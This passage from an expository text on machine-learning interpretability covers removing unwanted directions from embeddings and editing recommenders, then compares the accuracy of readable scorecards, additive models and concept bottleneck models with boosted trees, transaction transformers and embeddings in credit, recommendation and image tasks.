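Developers can also repair learned representations directly. The most general way is to retrain the model. If the fault lies in the objective, readable inputs make little difference to the repair. The makers of the American health score greatly reduced its bias by changing what it predicted, and the same change would work on a model built from embeddings. Retraining can create new faults in either kind of system, as when Amsterdam's reweighting widened the gap between parents and non-parents.

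A cheaper method is to remove a direction from the embedding. Suppose a linear probe or a concept activation vector has found a direction *v* of length 1 that represents an unwanted property. The developer subtracts from each user's vector *x* the part that lies along it:

new *x* = *x* − (*x* · *v*)*v*

If *x* is (2, 1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), then *x* · *v* is 2, and subtracting 2*v* from *x* gives (0.8, −0.6). The user's score for a film at (4, −3) stays at 5, because that film lies at right angles to *v*. The score for a film at (1, 3) falls from 5 to −1. The drop is right if the film suited the user only because of the unwanted property. But the subtraction also removes any legitimate interest that lies along the same direction. Removing gender from a shop's embeddings, for example, may make its clothing recommendations worse for everyone.

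The repair can also fail while appearing to succeed. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* describes an edit that pushed the model's internal representation of a user away from the romance genre and towards crime. A probe's estimate of the probability that the user preferred crime rose from 6% to 100%, so an auditor who checked only the probe would have concluded that the edit had worked. But the average predicted rating of crime items fell slightly, from 3.999 to 3.984, and their average position in a list of 330 moved by at most 0.2 places. Interventions on sparse autoencoder components have changed recommendations much more reliably in some systems, but a developer still has to test the recommendations themselves after any such edit.

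To delete a person's data, a film recommender can discard their vector at once, but their ratings also helped determine the films' vectors, which remain. In the one-number model, the same formula gives a film's number from its users' numbers. Suppose two users, each with the number 1, rated a film +2 and −1. With *λ* = 1, the film's number is 1/3. If the second user leaves and the company recomputes the film's number, it becomes 2/2, or 1, and the film's predicted rating for the remaining user triples. For a film with thousands of ratings, the change would be tiny.

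Completely removing one person's influence from a large recommender means retraining it without their data. The same is true of a scorecard, because its weights were fitted to past borrowers' records, but refitting a dozen weights takes far less computation.

When full retraining is too slow, developers can try to remove particular bad recommendations from a trained model. *Better Late Than Never* (2024) calls this recommendation editing and sets three goals for it: stop the recommendations that someone has reported, stop similar ones that nobody has reported yet, and leave the rest unchanged. Mozilla's test of YouTube measured roughly the second goal. The goals apply equally to a model with named features, where deleting one bad input can leave its proxies in place.

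## What readable features cost in accuracy

A lender that replaces a scorecard with a neural network that processes bank transactions changes two things at once. It swaps a simple formula for a complex one, and it swaps inputs that people defined for inputs that the network computes. If *A* stands for accuracy, the two changes have separate costs for anyone who wants to stay with the scorecard:

formula cost = *A*(complex formula, named features) − *A*(simple formula, named features)

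feature cost = *A*(complex formula, raw data) − *A*(complex formula, named features)

Comparisons of "interpretable" and "black-box" models often measure only the accuracy lost by using a readable formula, not the accuracy lost by using readable features, because both models use the same table of named attributes. Either choice can also improve accuracy.

### Simple formulas on credit data

Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, tested 33 methods on 14 sets of loans. The smallest had 1,000 borrowers and the largest 532,428, and between 6.7% and 40% of borrowers defaulted. These are the average AUCs of five of the methods:

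| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.715 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.725 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.747 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.750 |
| TabPFN-3 (tabular foundation model) | 0.764 |

TabPFN-3 is a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables. A lender gives it a table of past borrowers and their outcomes, along with the new applicants, and it predicts the applicants' outcomes without further training. It beat logistic regression on all 14 datasets and CatBoost on 13.

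All five methods start from named features, so the differences in their scores come from how they combine those features. Logistic regression scored 0.035 below CatBoost and 0.050 below TabPFN-3, but only about 0.011 below XGBoost. The choice of boosting program therefore mattered almost as much as the choice between trees and logistic regression.

However, the comparison only partly tests readable models. Baesens and colleagues included no additive models, and they reduced any dataset with more than 99 features to at most 99 mixtures of those features. On those datasets, even the logistic regression had unreadable inputs.

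They also didn't sort each feature's values into ranges, as a scorecard developer would. Sorting lets a scorecard give different points to different ages without assuming that risk rises steadily with age, but it doesn't always close the accuracy gap. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026) sorted the values into ranges in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*. On a well-known dataset of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers, their logistic regression still had an AUC of about 0.719, against 0.775 for XGBoost.

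Kanziga and colleagues then combined the two methods by adding a correction from boosted trees to the scorecard's prediction. The combined model had an AUC of 0.776, so it recovered all the lost accuracy. To show how much of each prediction remains readable, they calculate

readable share = scorecard prediction ÷ (scorecard prediction + size of the correction)

If the scorecard predicts 0.20 and the correction is 0.10, the readable share is 67%, and the model counts as mainly opaque for that person. When the task was to predict who had a bank account, using survey data from four East African countries, the model was 18 percentage points more likely to be mainly opaque for rural people than for urban people. It was 32 points more likely to be mainly opaque for people with at most a primary education than for those with more schooling.

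This suggests that some groups may be more likely than others to lose a readable explanation, but part of the difference may come from how the readable share is measured. With the same correction of 0.10, someone whose scorecard prediction was 0.80 would have a readable share of 89%. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio favours people with high predictions, and rural and less educated people are probably less likely to have accounts.

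Additive models outperform plain logistic regression in some comparisons. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) trained three models on loans made by the American platform Lending Club up to July 2015 and tested them on loans from the following three and a half years. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.665, XGBoost 0.669 and an explainable boosting machine, the type of additive model that Amsterdam used, 0.674. The models were not tuned extensively, so a better-tuned XGBoost might have matched the additive model. Still, these results show no sign that the additive model's restricted formula reduced its accuracy.

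*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) gives broader evidence from 300 tabular datasets on many subjects. Its additive model, which also has terms for pairs of features, ranked in the top third of more than 30 methods. When the researchers removed connected regions from the training data of 40 datasets and tested on those regions, the additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM. This matters to a lender because new applicants can differ from past borrowers.

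The model is less readable than the word "additive" suggests, because it has a term for every pair of features. With 20 features, a reader would have to inspect 190 surfaces as well as 20 curves. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that a version without pairs did less well. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on several features in combination, though they remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

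### From an AUC gap to approvals and defaults

An AUC gap of 0.035 is hard to judge without knowing what it does to loans. Suppose that 10,000 people apply, 2,000 of them would default, and the lender approves the 7,000 with the lowest predicted risk. Suppose also that the risk scores of people who would repay form a bell curve, and that the scores of those who would default form another of the same width, with its centre *d* widths (standard deviations) higher. Then

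AUC = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The average AUCs of logistic regression, CatBoost and TabPFN-3 correspond to values of *d* of about 0.80, 0.95 and 1.02. The lender's cut-off *t* is the score at which it approves 7,000 people:

8,000 × Φ(*t*) + 2,000 × Φ(*t* − *d*) = 7,000

| Method | Approved and repay | Approved and default | Refused but would have repaid |
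|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6,077 | 923 | 1,923 |
| CatBoost | 6,167 | 833 | 1,833 |
| TabPFN-3 | 6,206 | 794 | 1,794 |

Switching from logistic regression to CatBoost prevents 90 of the 923 defaults, about a tenth. If the lender loses €3,000 on each default and earns €300 on each repaid loan, the switch is worth 90 × €3,300, or €297,000. Alternatively, the lender could keep defaults at 923 and approve 353 more people who would repay.

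Using a simple formula also harms some applicants. The logistic regression rejects 90 more people who would have repaid than CatBoost does. These people could read exactly why they lost points, but if their records were accurate, they would find no error to dispute.

The example depends on the bell curves and on where the lender sets its cut-off. AUC averages over all possible cut-offs, so two models with the same AUC can perform differently near the lender's cut-off. AUC also measures only how well a model ranks people, not how accurate its predicted probabilities are. On average across the 14 datasets, logistic regression predicted the overall default rate to within 0.1 percentage points. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults in every dataset, by 1.4 points on average, so a lender would have to adjust the model's predictions before using them to set interest rates.

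### Learning from transactions

A lender has to compare named features with the raw records behind them to measure how much accuracy is lost by using the features. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the digital bank Nubank did this with a model called nuFormer. Nubank's existing model applied boosted trees to 291 named features. Some, such as average spending over a period, summarised transactions, and others, such as credit bureau scores, came from other sources.

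NuFormer converts each transaction into a short series of codes for its date, its direction, its amount (in one of 21 ranges) and the words of its description. A transformer first learns to predict the next code in customers' histories. Nubank then trains it together with a second network, which processes the named features, to predict whether a customer will be 65 days late on a payment six months later.

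The combined model's AUC was 1.25% higher than the existing model's. Braithwaite and colleagues give only this relative figure, not the AUC itself. If the existing model's AUC was 0.75, the combined model's would be about 0.759. In the example above, that increase would prevent about 25 of 832 defaults. The gain persisted over six months of later data, and Nubank now uses the model for more than 100 million customers in one market. In a second market, the same method raised the AUC for credit default by 1.81%.

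A smaller experiment, on ten million records, shows what happens when the bank removes either kind of input:

| Inputs | AUC relative to the combined model |
|---|---|
| Named features and transactions | baseline |
| Named features only | 0.96% lower |
| Transactions only | 2.83% lower |

The model that used only raw transactions did worse than the one that used only named features, so the feature cost, as defined above, was negative here. The raw-transaction model was at a disadvantage, since the transformer had only about 81 transactions per customer and no bureau scores. Still, the result suggests that a lender would gain the most accuracy by adding learned representations to named features rather than replacing them.

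Combining hand-made features with a learned embedding still reduces what a customer can read. Braithwaite and colleagues report that removing 90% of the hand-made transaction features that nuFormer had made redundant caused no loss of performance. A bank that did this would keep the bureau score as a named input, but much of its information about the customer's spending would be in the embedding.

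Other financial companies have built similar models. *CADENCE* (2026) describes one from Revolut, which was trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million users and adapted to credit scoring and other tasks. It also mentions models at Visa and Featurespace. More computation doesn't help with every task. A hundredfold increase in the size of Revolut's model made almost no difference when it predicted whether a subscription payment would recur.

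### Recommendation

Older recommendation systems already relied on embeddings of users and items, so recent comparisons test whether hand-made features still add anything. *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, a 2024 paper from Meta, describes replacing most of these features with the sequence of each user's actions. Meta's previous models used thousands of features, and engineers had derived many of them from raw signals, for example by keeping running counts of a user's recent activity. In live tests, the new system improved the main engagement measure by 12.4%.

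When the older type of model was also tested with only the raw inputs that the new one used, its predictions became worse. The hand-made features had therefore helped the older model, while the new one could recover much of the same information from the sequence. The 12.4% difference doesn't measure the effect of the features alone, because the new model also had a different design and up to 1.5 trillion parameters. X also removed its hand-made features in 2026.

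The Chinese delivery company Meituan got a different result with MTGR, a recommender based on Meta's design. In a 2025 paper, it reported that dropping "cross features" significantly reduced accuracy and that making the model larger did not compensate. A cross feature describes a user and an item together, such as how often a customer has ordered from a certain restaurant. Meituan therefore kept these features and processed them alongside the sequence of actions. It reported its largest improvement in nearly two years, though each prediction took 65 times as much computation as before.

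The number of times a customer has ordered from a restaurant is probably a strong predictor of whether they will order there again. An engineer can give a model that count directly, whereas a sequence model has to find the orders in a long history and learn that their number matters. Meta and Meituan recommend different things to different users, so their results don't show how much hand-made features would help another company.

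Written descriptions of items can also improve a recommender's accuracy. Braithwaite and colleagues cite work in which replacing item identification numbers with language-model embeddings of the items improved results on standard tests by 15% to 20%. A description is available from a product's first day, before there are any ratings or purchases from which to learn an embedding. People can read the description, but not the embedding made from it.

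### Image recognition

Concept bottleneck models come closest to a direct test of how much accuracy is lost by using readable features, because researchers can compare them with a classifier built on the same network. For some newer models, a language model lists visible features of each category and other software finds those features in the images, so people don't have to label the features themselves.

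Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a concept bottleneck model on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. One added layer converts CLIP's embedding of an image into concept values, and another does the same for the name of each category. For each category, the model multiplies the two values for each concept and adds up the five largest products. After scaling, it picks the category with the highest total. The unrestricted alternative is a linear classifier that uses CLIP's image embedding directly.

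| Images | Concept model | Unrestricted classifier | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (everyday objects and animals) | 81.9% | 83.9% | 2.0 |
| Food | 93.4% | 95.2% | 1.8 |
| Pets | 91.2% | 95.1% | 3.9 |
| Textures | 75.6% | 82.1% | 6.5 |
| Birds | 75.0% | 84.5% | 9.5 |

On ImageNet the loss in accuracy is small, and Shi and colleagues' model is much more accurate than earlier concept models. With a smaller version of CLIP and five concepts per answer, it correctly identified 70.5% of images, compared with 59.7% for the best earlier model they tested.

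The limit of five concepts matters because a long list can make a concept model look better than it is. Suppose CLIP represents an image by 500 numbers, and a concept layer multiplies these by random weights to produce 1,000 values. A linear classifier can learn to undo the multiplication, so it will be as accurate as an unrestricted classifier even though the "concepts" mean nothing. With only five values to add up, the classifier can't do this so easily.

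The model can still take other shortcuts, because Shi and colleagues train its concept values partly to improve the final answer, which can cause leakage. Some concept names also nearly repeat the answer. The model supports "crane" with the concept "cranes", and in one case it wrongly predicted "barbershop" because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop". An auditor learns less from these names than from a list of parts or colours, so an informative explanation would probably lower accuracy by more than 2.0 points.

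In a separate test, the model's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 81.74% to 87.06% after a program strengthened the concepts present in each image. For the training images, however, Shi and colleagues had used their detection software to look only for concepts associated with the correct category. If they labelled the test images the same way, the corrections also revealed the category, and the 87.06% is a poor guide to what a person could achieve without knowing it.

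### The gaps side by side

| Field and type of cost | Readable option | Alternative | Gain from the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, formula (Baesens and colleagues) | Logistic regression | CatBoost | 0.035 AUC |
| Credit, formula (Schwartz and colleagues) | Additive model | XGBoost | −0.006 AUC |
| Credit, features (Braithwaite and colleagues) | 291 named features | Named features and transactions | 1.25% higher AUC |
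| Recommendation, features and design (Meta) | Many hand-made features | Sequences of actions | 12.4% more engagement |
| Recommendation, features (Meituan) | Hand-made cross features | Same type of model without them | Significant loss |
| Images, features (Shi and colleagues) | Named concepts on ImageNet | Embedding | 2.0 percentage points |
| Images, features (Shi and colleagues) | Named concepts for birds | Embedding | 9.5 percentage points |

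The rows use different units, so they can't be ranked against one another. The recommendation rows also don't measure how much accuracy a fully readable recommender would lose, because the older systems used embeddings too.

### Why the cost varies

Using readable features tends to sacrifice little accuracy when people already record the facts that matter. On the Lending Club data, a borrower's FICO score and the size of the loan were the two most important features in all three of Schwartz and colleagues' models. A FICO score condenses years of borrowing into one number, which leaves less for a complex formula to add. Adding features beyond the ten most important barely improved performance.

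Shi and colleagues also tested their model with a fixed list of 15,000 general concepts and no training on the bird photographs. It identified 36.3% of the birds, compared with 62.3% for CLIP. They suggest the list may have lacked the detailed attributes needed to tell species apart.

The loss in accuracy also depends on the amount of data. Baesens and colleagues reduced nine of the credit datasets to 750 borrowers each. Logistic regression then had an average AUC of 0.673 and CatBoost 0.677, so a lender with that little data would lose almost no accuracy by choosing the simpler formula. In another experiment, on six datasets, they removed defaulters until only 0.25% of the remaining borrowers had defaulted. Logistic regression moved slightly ahead of CatBoost, at 0.689 against 0.683, although it had been well behind when 15% defaulted.

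Pretrained models weaken this advantage. TabPFN-3 reached 0.700 with 750 borrowers and 0.718 with the rarest defaults, because it had already learned from other tables how features tend to relate to outcomes. A small lender used to lose little accuracy by choosing logistic regression, because it lacked the data to train anything better, but this is becoming less true.

Relying on named features alone loses more accuracy when more raw data is available. Adding a transformer trained on 20 million records improved on Nubank's existing model by 0.37% with 24 million parameters and by 0.62% with 330 million. With 203 million training records, the gain was 1.25%. Longer transaction histories also helped, especially with the larger transformer.

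When data is scarce and people know the rule, named concepts can make a model much better. Skirzyński and colleagues trained models on 1,000 pictures of completed Sudoku boards, half of them valid. The concept model first checked each row, column and block, while an ordinary network had to learn what makes a whole board valid. Both could leave uncertain boards to a person, but had to reach 99% accuracy on the rest. The concept model could classify 79.8% of the boards, and the ordinary network only 2.6%.

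Much of the remaining variation comes from how complete the concept list is. The strict bird model was much less accurate with a list of 22 concepts, which left out most of the attributes, but nobody knows exactly what a complete list for real photographs would contain. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore invented a task in which models sort pictures of robots into two types by a rule the researchers wrote. An unrestricted network was right about 88% of the time.

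| Concept list | Accuracy | Accuracy after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|
| The concepts in the rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Concepts people would list from the training pictures | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Concepts written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |

The list in the second row included the six foot shapes from training, but not the general idea of pointed feet, which the rule used. In the test, 40% of the robots had other foot shapes, which no correction could describe. With the language model's list, true corrections made the answers worse because they removed leaked information the model had relied on.

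These robot images are much simpler than real ones, so the percentages don't carry over to other tasks. They do show that a concept model can outperform an unrestricted network if it has the right concepts and someone to correct them. They also show that automatic lists can greatly reduce accuracy, although Shi and colleagues' automatic list reduced it only slightly on ImageNet.

### Does troubleshooting close the gap?

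Rudin objects to figures like these because a comparison on a fixed dataset leaves out the improvements people make after reading a model. The objection is fair to raise against Baesens and colleagues' comparison, in which nobody studied the logistic regressions and improved them.

Schwartz and colleagues replaced some heavily overlapping features, which raised the additive model's AUC from 0.6720 to 0.6725 and XGBoost's from 0.6641 to 0.6658. XGBoost, the less readable model, gained slightly more. This was a modest edit, and a search for wrong records might have achieved more. Still, improvements to named features can help both kinds of model, in which case they don't necessarily narrow the gap.

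Inspection of the additive model did reveal an odd pairwise term, which implied that people with higher incomes and smaller loans were more likely to default than people with lower incomes and larger loans. Schwartz and colleagues tested versions with up to nine pairwise terms and found that they improved performance by at most 0.4%, so a lender could leave them all out. This would make the model more plausible and about as accurate, which is valuable to an auditor but doesn't support the claim that troubleshooting raises accuracy. SCHUFA gave up more accuracy when it dropped variables that were hard to explain.

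Nubank's experience is harder to answer with Rudin's reply. Its earlier improvements came from new sources of data and new signals, and Braithwaite and colleagues say that nuFormer's gain was about three times that of a typical successful upgrade. Analysts might therefore need about three ordinary rounds of improvements to named features to match it. Those earlier upgrades were to boosted trees, so the comparison can't show what a team with a readable formula would have found.

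Teams can also troubleshoot opaque models. Nubank automatically compares current transaction records with older copies to detect changes. It found that early repayments of "buy now, pay later" purchases were altering the dates of earlier transactions, which gave the model information from the future. Finding this error required readable transaction records, but it didn't require interpreting an embedding.

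People can also make a readable model worse while trying to improve it. In the robot task, Skirzyński and colleagues prevented the model from counting knees as evidence against one type of robot. A developer could reasonably make this change, because both types can have knees and the model detected them no better than chance. Removing this unreliable evidence improved accuracy at first, but knees did matter in the true rule. When someone corrected every concept, the edited model gained only one or two percentage points while the original gained about eight, which left the original more accurate.
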